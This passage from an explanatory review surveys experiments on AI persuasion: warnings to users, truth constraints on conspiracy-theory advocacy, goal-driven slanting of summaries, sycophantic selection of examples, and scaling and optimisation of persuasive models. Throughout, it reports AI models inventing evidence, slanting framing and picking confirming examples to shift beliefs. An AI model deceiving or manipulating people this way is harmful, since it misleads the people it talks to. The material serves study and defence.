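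Knowledge of what the speaker could have said seems to matter more. The children could compare a lesson with the toy. The judges knew that there were five sticks and that the longest possible was nine inches, so they could easily see that a six-inch stick was weak evidence. The sellers knew that the buyer could have answered yes or no, but a sentence about the firm's history sounds like an answer and does not look weak.

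Feedback can make up for knowledge that listeners lack at the start. Receivers in the disclosure game did not have to work out what silence meant if they could repeatedly see the withheld information. The sellers got feedback only once, after the negotiation was over.

These experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove which condition caused their results to vary. That would require varying the conditions within one experiment, for example by giving some sellers ten practice negotiations and revealing the truth after each.

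The weak evidence effect gives listeners little protection against a persuader with a large stock of facts, because it penalises speakers who have to use weak evidence. With sticks of random length, the chance that at least one is a full nine inches is 45 per cent for five sticks and 97 per cent for thirty. A persuader with thirty sticks will hardly ever have to show a six-inch one, so the listener will seldom see the weak evidence that makes people suspicious. To allow for this, the listener has to know or guess how many sticks the persuader has.

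### Warning people that an AI may be selective

A warning can alert listeners to the speaker's aim, even if it can't identify what is missing. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. The paper is from September 2026 and has not yet been peer reviewed. Participants gave their view on a political subject, talked with an AI model instructed to change it, and gave their view again. The AI argued against their position, or in a random direction if they started between 40 and 60 on a 100-point scale.

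Before the conversation, some participants read a short general warning that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they "may present information in a biased or selective way". In the second experiment, another group read the same warning plus a sentence stating that the AI had instructions to make them agree (or disagree) with a particular statement. The table shows how much less people changed their views with each warning than without one.

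| Experiment | Warning | Reduction (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing policy, 1,992 people | General | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| Fifteen political questions, 1,216 people | General | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| Fifteen political questions, 1,216 people | General, plus the AI's goal | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |

Naming the AI's goal added almost nothing, perhaps because the goal is obvious after a message or two, when the AI keeps disagreeing with you. But the comparison is rough, and the real difference could be two or three points in either direction.

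Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut persuasion by 48 per cent, with an interval from 37 to 59 per cent. The general warning alone cut it by an estimated 46 per cent. So a little over half of the persuasion remained, even though people had read minutes earlier that the AI might be trying to manipulate them.

How many points that is depends on the calculation. People who saw no warning moved by 8.4 points on average, and 52 per cent of that is 4.4. But when the researchers pooled the reductions in points instead of percentages, the warnings removed only 2.1 points, which would leave 6.3 of the 8.4, or three-quarters. The results differ because the averages weight the topics differently. The 8.4 is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3.

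Part of the 8.4 may not be persuasion. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a less extreme one when asked again, and because the AI argued against most participants' starting views, this drift would look like persuasion. A warning wouldn't reduce the drift, so if it made up much of the movement, the warnings removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the headline figure implies. The result could also be biased the other way, because people who have just read a warning about manipulation may not like to admit that the manipulation worked on them. In the housing experiment, one of the five measures was a choice of which of two charities should receive $100, so a purely verbal show of resistance is less likely to explain the whole result.

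The warning mentions mistakes, manipulation and one-sidedness together, so it is unclear how much of its effect came from making people think about omissions. It also had little effect on general trust in AI. On a 100-point scale, trust fell 0.8 points more among people who saw a warning, a difference that could be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protects people against political persuasion without putting them off AI in general.

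A listener who resists more is not necessarily better informed. Someone who halves the effect of everything an AI tells them will be misled less when the AI is hiding the better case, but will also learn less when it is right. The experiments mostly used contested questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. Trying the rest of the toy, as Gweon's six-year-olds did, is more useful than just thinking less of the teacher. Orchinik and Rand report how far people's attitudes moved, so it remains unclear whether a warning would lead adults to look for the other side.

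## What AI persuasion loses when it must keep to the truth

A warning is meant to make listeners more careful, whereas a truth constraint limits what the persuader can say. How much influence the persuader loses depends on how much of it came from false statements and whether there are enough true ones to replace them.

Costello and colleagues measured this loss by having AI models argue about conspiracy theories. Each of their 3,996 American participants named a theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for half believing it. One wondered whether the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. A model then argued for or against the theory in a text conversation, which typically lasted five or six minutes in the first three of the four studies. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. An AI fact-checker with web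 access rated 91 per cent of the theories false, so a model arguing for a theory was nearly always defending a false conclusion.

### When the model may lie

In the first two studies, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence. The first study used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In the third, they told standard GPT-4o that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows how far belief moved in the direction the model argued and what percentage of the model's supporting claims were false, meaning the fact-checker rated them below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

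| Model | Shift when arguing for the theory (pp) | False claims when arguing for it (%) | Shift when arguing against it (pp) | False claims when arguing against it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 26.5 | 12.1 | 11.8 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 22.8 | 12.9 | 4.5 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.55 | 5.9 | 10.98 | 4.0 |

Models that could lie promoted the theories about as well as they debunked them. Participants did not seem to notice that one side was less accurate. In the first study, they rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against, and rated the model as about equally unbiased in both cases. They had little basis for judging whether a claim was plausible, because they were undecided and could not easily verify it during the conversation.

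The same thing happens with questions that have a definite answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which could also lie. In the last discussion, the model always argued against the student's answer to a question they felt unsure about. Among 123 students in the first experiment, it changed their minds 82 per cent of the time when its answer was wrong and 76 per cent when it was right, a difference that could be due to chance. Across four experiments, arguing for the truth made the model more persuasive only when people were very confident in their own answer. Mercier would expect this, since a firm belief gives people something to check a claim against.

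If undecided listeners can't tell true claims from false ones, requiring a persuader to make only true claims will favour true conclusions mainly by limiting what the persuader can say.

### When the model must be accurate

When the AI was required to keep to the truth, arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 4.55 points (95 per cent interval 2.51 to 6.58), compared with 11.9 points without the requirement. Debunking worked about as well in both cases.

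Part of the fall came from conversations in which the model was told to promote the theory but didn't try to. These made up 14.8 per cent of the conversations with that instruction, and they lowered belief by an average of 14.4 points. Costello and colleagues reviewed 60 of them and found that the model often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to set out accurate facts. In some cases, then, the model may have failed to promote the theory more because it had few true things to say for it than because it was unwilling.

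When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was about 7.6 points, or 64 per cent of the standard model's 11.9. If those conversations had kept the full 11.9 points, the average would still have fallen to about 8 because of the conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. This non-compliance therefore explains roughly half of the fall from 11.9 to 4.55, and weaker persuasion explains the rest. Costello and colleagues attribute the fall largely to non-compliance, which seems too strong.

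Someone who wants to mislead people can look for a model that follows instructions, so the 64 per cent figure is a better guide to how much persuasive power they would lose by keeping to the truth. But the figure could understate or overstate that loss. If the model refused to argue for the theories with the fewest facts in their favour, the remaining conversations were the easier ones, and the loss is larger. The model was also instructed to aim for both accuracy and persuasion, which may have made it hedge more than a determined advocate would. In that case, the loss is smaller.

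To set refusals aside, the researchers also compared conversations in which the model promoted a theory as instructed with debunking conversations in which it would have promoted the theory if asked. Debunking moved people 3.09 points further, with an interval from 0.06 to 6.12. True conclusions therefore have some advantage when both sides must be accurate, but it could be very small.

#### Why debunking loses so little

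The constraint made the debunking model only slightly less persuasive because just 4.5 per cent of the standard model's claims against the theories were false.

Debunking also depends heavily on evidence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand told a model to debunk conspiracy theories without using evidence or reasoned counterarguments, and it lowered belief by only 3.81 points. A model told to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive made about a third fewer claims than one without that instruction, but was not detectably less persuasive.

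A debunker can apparently lose a third of its claims and remain nearly as persuasive. Under a quarter of the claims made by the model that promoted conspiracy theories were false, yet its effect fell by more than a third even when it complied. This suggests that its false claims were unusually persuasive. A model that can invent evidence can supply exactly what the listener says is missing, while a truthful model can do so only if that evidence exists. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the two findings come from different tasks.

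#### The most accurate conversations

Even under the constraint, 5.9 per cent of claims were false. A conversation with twelve relevant claims would therefore contain fewer than one false claim on average, but even one could account for much of the persuasion. To check this, Costello and colleagues separately analysed the quarter of promoting conversations with the highest average accuracy in each study. Belief rose by 10.7 points in these conversations in the first study, 11.5 in the second and 5.12 in the third. The last two figures are close to the averages for all promoting conversations in those studies, so a model does not need many falsehoods to make a false theory more believable. It can stress suggestive facts, leave out the context that explains them, or juxtapose two true claims so that they seem connected.

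However, the researchers didn't randomly assign accuracy. A theory that grew out of a real cover-up gives a model more true material than one about a flat Earth, and may also be easier to believe. The most accurate conversations could therefore have been persuasive because of their topics. This may explain why the most accurate quarter of conversations in the second study moved people by 11.5 points, while those that complied with the constraint moved them by only about 7.6.

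### Large shifts, corrections and public posts

Promoting and debunking had similar average effects when the model could lie, but debunking produced more very large changes. In the first study, 16 per cent of people in the debunking group moved at least 40 points towards the model's side, compared with 7 per cent in the promoting group. Some of this gap may come from the scale, because participants started at 55 on average, which left them more room to fall than to rise. The fourth study, which used newer models, also found more large changes from debunking.

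The 7 per cent figure also matters for the claim that a good enough persuader could convince nearly anyone of anything. A model free to invent evidence moved only about one undecided person in fourteen that far towards a conspiracy theory, but it had just a few minutes and did not test its messages in advance.

Beliefs that came from a single conversation were also easy to reverse. After the promoting conversations, participants read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. They then talked to a second model, which had the full transcript and was instructed to rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first study and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below its level before the first conversation. The belief of the participant who wondered about chemtrails rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, then fell to 10 after the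 correction.

This result is less reassuring when a model persuades by selecting true facts. A model that keeps to the truth leaves few false claims to rebut, so a corrector would have to supply the missing facts and explain why they matter. The corrections also came within minutes, from a source that knew exactly what the first model had said and what its instructions were. People who talk to a persuader in private will rarely get such corrections.

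The fourth study compared private belief with willingness to post. Its 1,272 participants wrote an imaginary social-media post before and after talking to one of four models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5.2. All four models were again allowed to invent evidence. Debunking cut the share of people who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22.2.

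Promoting the theories had much less effect on posting. Claude, Gemini and Grok raised private belief by 16 to 23 points, about as much as they lowered it when debunking. But the share of people who would post in favour of the theory rose by only 8.8 percentage points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, and each increase could be due to chance.

These participants were more cautious about posting than about believing, although Mercier would expect people to be less vigilant about something as low-stakes as a post. Costello and colleagues suggest that people dislike sharing things that may be false and that doing so can harm their reputation. If so, convincing people of an idea does not remove their reluctance to share it, and a persuader who wants the idea to spread has to overcome that reluctance too.

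### A persuader that did not search for the best truths

The truth-constrained result comes from one version of GPT-4o released in August 2024. The newer models in the fourth study could lie, so their larger effects don't show what they would achieve with accurate claims alone. GPT-5.2 came closest to a constrained model, because only 3.6 per cent of its claims were false when it was told to promote a theory. But it mostly argued against the theory instead, which lowered belief by 14.0 points on average. That result reflects how its developer had trained it to behave, so it doesn't show how well the model could mislead people with true statements if it tried.

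Nobody optimised GPT-4o's choice of true statements. It replied to each message as it arrived, without first testing possible replies on a model of the listener. The 7.6 points from compliant conversations are therefore one model's result with little preparation, and a better-prepared truthful persuader might shift people much more.

The participants were also undecided at the start. A truthful persuader might achieve much less with someone who is certain the moon landings happened and can probably recall facts that an undecided person can't.

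The comparison between 11.9 and 4.55 is limited because the researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of randomly assigning people to a constrained or an unconstrained model. Participants averaged 59 years old in the second study and 48 in the third. The researchers also treat the third study's results as exploratory because they had not preregistered its analysis. But the effect of debunking hardly changed between the two studies, so a general difference in how persuadable the groups were is unlikely to explain the fall.

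### What models do with six true facts

GPT-4o could draw on everything it had learned in training, so nobody can list the facts it left out. With the JANUS benchmark, researchers can list the omitted facts because a model writes both its neutral summary and its goal-driven one from the same six facts. Giannouris and colleagues ran the benchmark on 12 versions of AI models.

The models mentioned 99.6 per cent of the adverse facts in neutral summaries and still mentioned 98.5 per cent when they had a goal. A small version of Meta's Llama model had the biggest drop, from 99.2 to 95.8 per cent.

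Order and wording changed more. A goal raised the ordering score by an average of 0.106. With three good facts and three bad ones, this is roughly equivalent to putting the good fact first in one more of the nine possible good-bad pairs. The framing score rose by 0.202, equivalent to about one mention in five changing from neutral to favourable wording. All 12 versions reliably shifted their framing and 11 shifted their ordering, but only seven reliably gave favourable facts more space. One summary described a health plan that covers out-of-network care only in listed emergencies as having an "emergency safety net".

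These models had little reason to leave facts out, since six fit easily into a short summary. Even an honest adviser who knows a thousand facts about a job has to omit most of them in any conversation. The benchmark therefore shows that a model with a goal will slant the facts it includes, but it provides little evidence about how the model would choose from a large set.

An instruction can reduce this slant. When Giannouris and colleagues told two models to cover every fact without softening or amplifying its costs or benefits, the shift in framing fell by almost two-thirds in both. This instruction is stricter than an ordinary truth constraint, which would still allow a phrase like "just $8,900". But the instruction works only when someone can specify which facts a fair summary must cover.

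#### Whether readers respond to the slant

The benchmark's scores measure slant in texts, not changes in readers' beliefs. The only human evidence comes from a small check of the scores, in which two people compared the summaries in the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring pairs. They found the goal-driven summary more misleading in 56 per cent of judgements on the high-scoring pairs and 14 per cent on the low-scoring pairs. This supports using the scores to measure slant, but the judges had all six facts in front of them, and nobody measured whether their opinions changed.

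Other experiments suggest that wording alone may have only a small effect. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), researchers had a language model replace emotive words in partisan news with milder ones while keeping the story's structure. Conservative readers did not find the edited articles detectably less biased. The researchers concluded that changing surface wording leaves the underlying argument intact. But they were trying to remove slant, and changing words might work better for adding it.

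Wording may also affect true and false claims differently. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports 2,400 human judgements about whether claims were accurate, half of them about true claims and half about false ones. The claims appeared either in their original wording or in reworded versions, some of which were more emotional or appealed to consensus. Acceptance of false claims varied with the wording, while acceptance of true claims did not vary reliably. A truthful persuader might therefore gain less from rewording than a liar does. The evidence is weak, however, because finding a reliable effect for false claims but not for true ones does not establish that the two effects differ.

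Emphasis had a clearer effect on readers in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics, some with an AI summary that emphasised either benefits or harms. Compared with no summary, the benefit version made attitudes more favourable by about 0.25 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers typically differ), and the harm version made them less favourable by about 0.27. The two versions therefore left readers about half a standard deviation apart.

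A harm summary affected attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle, but the difference for benefit summaries could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues varied emphasis and position but not accuracy, so their results don't show what a rule against false statements would change.

### When only the choice of examples differs

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) came closer to isolating selection. They adapted a classic puzzle in which people try to discover the rule behind a sequence of three numbers. The rule in their version was that all three numbers are even. All 557 participants first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated how likely their guess was to be right. An AI then showed them two more sequences, one at a time, and they guessed and rated again after each.

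Many people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two". The AI can show them 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, or 2-8-14, which fits only the real rule. Both are true examples, so the AI can strengthen or weaken a wrong belief without giving false information.

As with the adviser's hand-picked former employees, the danger comes from treating chosen examples as if they were random. Suppose one in ten random sequences of even numbers goes up by two. Someone who sees two more sequences that go up by two, and treats them as random, would move from even odds to 100 to 1 in favour of the narrow rule. If the AI chose those sequences to fit the guess, the odds should stay even.

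Batista and Griffiths prove that if a chatbot draws its examples from whatever rule each person proposes, people who reason perfectly but don't know the examples are chosen this way will get no closer to the truth on average, although each grows more confident. In their experiment, they randomly assigned participants to AIs that chose sequences in different ways.

| How the AI chose its sequences | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) | Participants who found the rule (%) |
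|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | +9.5 | 8.4 |
| To conflict with the guess | −20.6 | 14.1 |
| From a random list of even-number sequences | −56.8 | 29.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | +5.4 | 5.9 |

People's confidence in their guesses about the rule rose when the AI chose sequences that fit those guesses and fell sharply when the sequences were random, a difference of about 66 points. Every sequence in both groups followed the real rule. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which had no instructions on how to choose sequences, affected confidence about as much as the AI that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. A model can therefore strengthen a mistaken belief by choosing which true examples to show, even when nobody has told it to persuade.

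The 66 points are not directly comparable with Costello and colleagues' 4.55. Participants rated whatever rule they had in mind at the time, so their confidence would also fall if they gave up a wrong guess and tentatively adopted a better one. About 16 per cent of the random group gave no final rating, compared with 2 per cent of those whose AI confirmed their guesses, which may have distorted the difference.

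Number puzzles also make it easy to steer people by choosing which true statements to tell them, because people have little relevant knowledge and nothing at stake. The AI only had to support a guess that the participant had just made. A persuader with its own conclusion in mind would first have to find true statements that made the listener take that conclusion seriously.

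## Whether more capable AI persuaders change minds more

The GPT-4o that had to keep to the truth was a single model with no special preparation. Other researchers have tested larger models, models trained to persuade and models given different instructions, and have compared AI with some of the best human persuaders they could recruit. If people's resistance tightly limits how far they can be persuaded, making AI more capable should soon stop making a difference.

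*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* is the largest of these projects. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in three experiments covering 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven exchanges over nine minutes. GPT-4o shifted people's views 41 per cent more in conversation than with a 200-word message it had written.

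### Size, training and instructions

The researchers varied several features of the persuader separately. The table shows how much each one added.

| Change to the persuader | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's main training | 1.59 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 |
| Extra training on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | 0.26 |
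| Choosing each reply by its forecast effect (Llama models) | 2.32 |
| Choosing each reply by its forecast effect (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but the gain was small relative to the extra computation. If the trend continued, raising the persuasive effect from 10 to 20 points through size alone would take about two million times as much computation. Among models post-trained by their developers, size had no reliable effect on persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), which are thought to be much larger.

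That finishing process, called post-training, comes after a model has learned to predict text and shapes how it answers people. The researchers tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. In one, Llama models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this training made no detectable difference.

The other was a crude version of the predictor that people worry about. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to forecast how far a listener's opinion would move. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest forecast. This raised a small Llama model's effect on opinion from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter. All the drafts also followed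 the same strategy, so a system that could choose between strategies might gain more.

The researchers took the strategies from research on human persuasion and assigned them at random. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, the approach used in the Miami doorstep conversations, was less effective when an AI tried it than the basic instruction to be persuasive. So was moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's values.

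### More persuasive and less accurate

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81 per cent of all claims as more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 per cent when it was instructed to use information and 78 per cent under other instructions. That version was also about 13 points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor.

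This doesn't mean that the false claims persuaded people. In one condition, the researchers told the largest Llama model to make information up, and it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information instruction. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, the number of false claims also didn't help predict persuasion once the researchers had allowed for the total number of claims. Models pushed to produce more facts may make more false claims because they run out of accurate ones.

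This result is more encouraging for a truthful persuader than the one from conspiracy theories, where telling GPT-4o to keep to the truth reduced its effect by more than a third, even when it complied. Most policy questions have plenty of true arguments on each side, so a persuader has less need to invent any.

The researchers picked out the 500 conversations whose combination of model, training and instructions should have been most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. People who had disagreed at the start moved by 26.5 points. Each conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, and 30 per cent of these claims were inaccurate.

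### AI against expert persuaders

None of this shows how AI compares with a skilled human. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 18,978 typed conversations, most of them on ten British policy questions. Their human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to champion debaters, and the top performers in most groups could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
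|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved opinion by 13.9 points in the first two studies, and by about 13 when the researchers pooled all three studies of attitudes. The most persuasive person in the first two studies moved opinion by an estimated 9.9 points. The tournament winners had come through four rounds against more than a thousand rivals, and the canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy positions and had about eight hours of paid research time.

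Coaching didn't help the debaters much. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could be chance.

The gap closed when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. It was about as persuasive as the best people in the study, despite having far more facts available than any of them.

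### Whether the number of claims explains it

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI persuades more because it can fit more information into a conversation. They measure this by claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. In the earlier experiments, each extra claim was also associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion.

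The correlation is strong, but it is based on 13 group averages and could have more than one explanation. Slowing the AI also cut its explanations and examples, and made people wait a minute and a half for each reply. Still, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did. Listeners also noticed the loss of information most. Their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by about half that.

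The number of claims alone doesn't explain how persuasive the debaters were, though. Coaching added about 1.6 claims, a 54 per cent rise, which implies that they went from roughly three claims to between four and five. The slowed AI made 12 claims but was only as persuasive as they were. Either each debater's claim persuaded people more than each of the AI's, or the debaters were also persuading people in some way that counting claims doesn't measure.

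Even if making more claims does cause more persuasion, it could do so for several reasons. Each claim might add a little weight. Listeners might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without examining the items. Or a longer list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to the listener. Suppose each claim has a 5 per cent chance of being that point. A persuader then has a 14 per cent chance of including it with three claims, 46 per cent with 12, and 85 per cent with 37. If this last explanation is right, the job adviser doesn't need to predict whether the salary or the manager will appeal, because they can mention both, along with 35 other points.

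There is also some direct evidence against claim density. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. They reused the instruction that had worked best before, to argue with information, but it gave no overall advantage. GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side by 20.4 percentage points when simply told to persuade, but by only 11.0 when told to use information. GPT-4.1 had also done worse with the information instruction in the first experiment. Claude and Grok did slightly better with it.

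Chen and colleagues then had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for ten features. The use of sources, evidence and numbers had no detectable association with how far people's views moved. The strongest association was with calls to action, such as suggesting that the listener sign a petition. But a model may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already being persuaded, and a rating for sources and numbers isn't the same as a count of claims. Given the experiments, claim density is still a good description of what separated AI from humans in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, but a less reliable guide to making a given model more persuasive.

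The ranking of models also suggests that a more capable AI isn't necessarily a better persuader. Grok 4 came last in both experiments, although its developer had reported that it answered about half the questions on a very hard expert-level exam, twice as many as an OpenAI model released three months earlier.

### Listeners who can't tell true claims from false

In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had "lied or made things up" (correlation 0.05). Listeners felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion.

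This counts against one part of the vigilance account. On that account, people benefit from listening because they check plausibility and weigh arguments, which favours true messages over false ones. If listeners respond equally to both, the checks aren't having that effect in these conversations.

Mercier could fairly reply that people who have never seen a figure for the cost of a rail scheme know nothing that would conflict with a false one. Listeners might also have rejected absurd claims if the models had made them. So the finding is compatible with people checking claims for plausibility, but it shows that this checking gives little protection on the details of policy, where most people know few of the relevant facts. A conversation with 37 claims consists mostly of such details.

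Listeners like these give a persuader little immediate credit for keeping to the truth. Doing so also makes the persuader only slightly less persuasive, as long as it has enough true claims to fill the conversation.

### Opponents, donations and what lasts

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking with the AI for about a quarter of an hour, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with the various groups of humans. The small average shifts therefore came not only from people who already half agreed. But a little over half of the opponents still did not support the position after talking with the AI, which was the strongest persuader in the study.

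The AI's lead was larger when money was involved. In the Save the Children experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift from the £1 bonus by 6.6p compared with a neutral conversation. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves, increased it by 21.3p. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, though it also persuaded more people to give something.

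*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, found that AI persuasion had sizeable effects on whether people signed real petitions. But the methods that changed attitudes most weren't those that changed behaviour most, and conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act.

Most of the change in opinion also wore off. In September 2026, 2,782 of the participants from the three attitude studies answered the questions again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. In the donation study, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months, when participants had a new £1 to divide.

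Most of the shift in opinion seems to fade quickly, while a small part lasts. In the earlier experiments, about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If opinions had kept slipping back at that rate, about 0.01 per cent would remain after ten months, but the later study found 14 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

The AI's effects didn't fade faster than those of human persuaders, although the estimate for humans is too uncertain to show that the AI's effects lasted longer. If the AI had persuaded people by overwhelming them with text before they could think of objections, its effects should have faded faster, because opinions that people form with little thought tend not to last.

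### A ceiling nearby, or further gains

*Levers* mentions that there may be "hard psychological limits" to how far people can be persuaded, citing Mercier and Sperber, and that these could hold back further gains. The later results could be read as a sign that the limit is close, or as the start of a steady increase in persuasion now that persuaders have an advantage no human ever had.

Tournament winners, professional canvassers and world champions all finished between about 7 and 10 points, and eight hours of coaching hardly improved the scores of the best of them. An AI that could type faster reached almost 14. The human results alone would have made a good case for a ceiling, but they reflected how much people can recall and type in 15 minutes, as well as what listeners would accept. The AI's score may not be the ceiling either.

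But the listener's reading speed limits the advantage of typing faster. The AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation (294 words a reply, over about six and a half replies). An adult reading 240 words a minute needs eight minutes to read that, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a persuader could perhaps double the volume before the listener fell behind. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points, and if the same curve continued, doubling 37 would add between 2 and 3 more. After that, a persuader would have to find better claims to be more persuasive in the same time.

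There is also not yet much sign that persuasiveness rises steeply from one generation of models to the next. The best combinations in the experiments that ended in May 2025 reached 15.9 points. Hackenburg and colleagues' models, several of them newer, averaged 13 to 14 points between October 2025 and May 2026. These results don't prove that persuasiveness has stopped rising, because the issues and control groups differed and the 15.9 figure comes from a hand-picked set of conditions.

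Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models much more persuasive. They note that AI did no better than campaign advertisements in their earlier experiment, whereas newer models clearly beat them. On immigration, the models raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a short campaign video raised it by 13.5. This comparison is biased towards the AI because a conversation takes longer than a video of 30 to 60 seconds. The results still suggest that models became more persuasive between the two experiments, but they can't show whether that will continue.

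AI has probably already made a large one-off gain in persuasiveness from volume, and will probably make smaller gains from training and from choosing arguments better. It is no longer credible that persuasion in typed conversation with strangers peaks at the level of expert humans. We don't know how much higher the limit is, because every persuader so far has chosen its arguments with only rough forecasts of their effect.

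### Persuading people against their own interest

These results seem at first to refute a prediction by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They think the outcome of persuasion depends heavily on chance, and that humans are already close to the best anyone can do.

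The condition about self-interest matters because people lose nothing by changing a survey answer about rail policy. Narayanan and Kapoor objected to an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity willingly. Giving away part of £1 is even weaker evidence that people were persuaded to act against their self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction also covers teams of people with simple automated tools, but Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, so nobody has yet tested the AI against a debater with a stock of prepared paragraphs.

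*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, claims that events are already proving the prediction wrong. It cites a study in which GPT-4 often beat people in online debates, and several suicides linked to chatbots. The debates concerned opinions, so they don't meet the condition. The deaths do involve harm to the person and are a serious concern, but they don't show how much the chatbot contributed or whether a trained human would have had less influence.

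Still, the results weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor think speed gives machines a decisive advantage in only a few tasks, such as chess or controlling a nuclear reactor. Text persuasion now seems to be another, since the AI's lead disappeared when it had to write at human speed. They do say it's unclear how much allowance to make for small human limitations such as limited patience, and someone defending the prediction could count slow typing as one. But the prediction would then be compatible with much of what people worry about.

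People can also act against their own interest without knowing it. A listener who takes a bad job on one-sided advice doesn't see it as a sacrifice, because the adviser has changed what they believe is in their interest. A persuader who can shift beliefs may rarely need to talk anyone into knowingly harming themselves. The prediction could therefore hold for sacrifices people recognise and fail for those they don't. A good test would involve a choice with a real downside that became clear only later, which is hard to arrange ethically.

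### Outside paid surveys

The participants in these experiments had all agreed to take part and were paid. The 2026 American midterm campaigns offer a first look at how AI persuaders affect people who aren't paid to listen.

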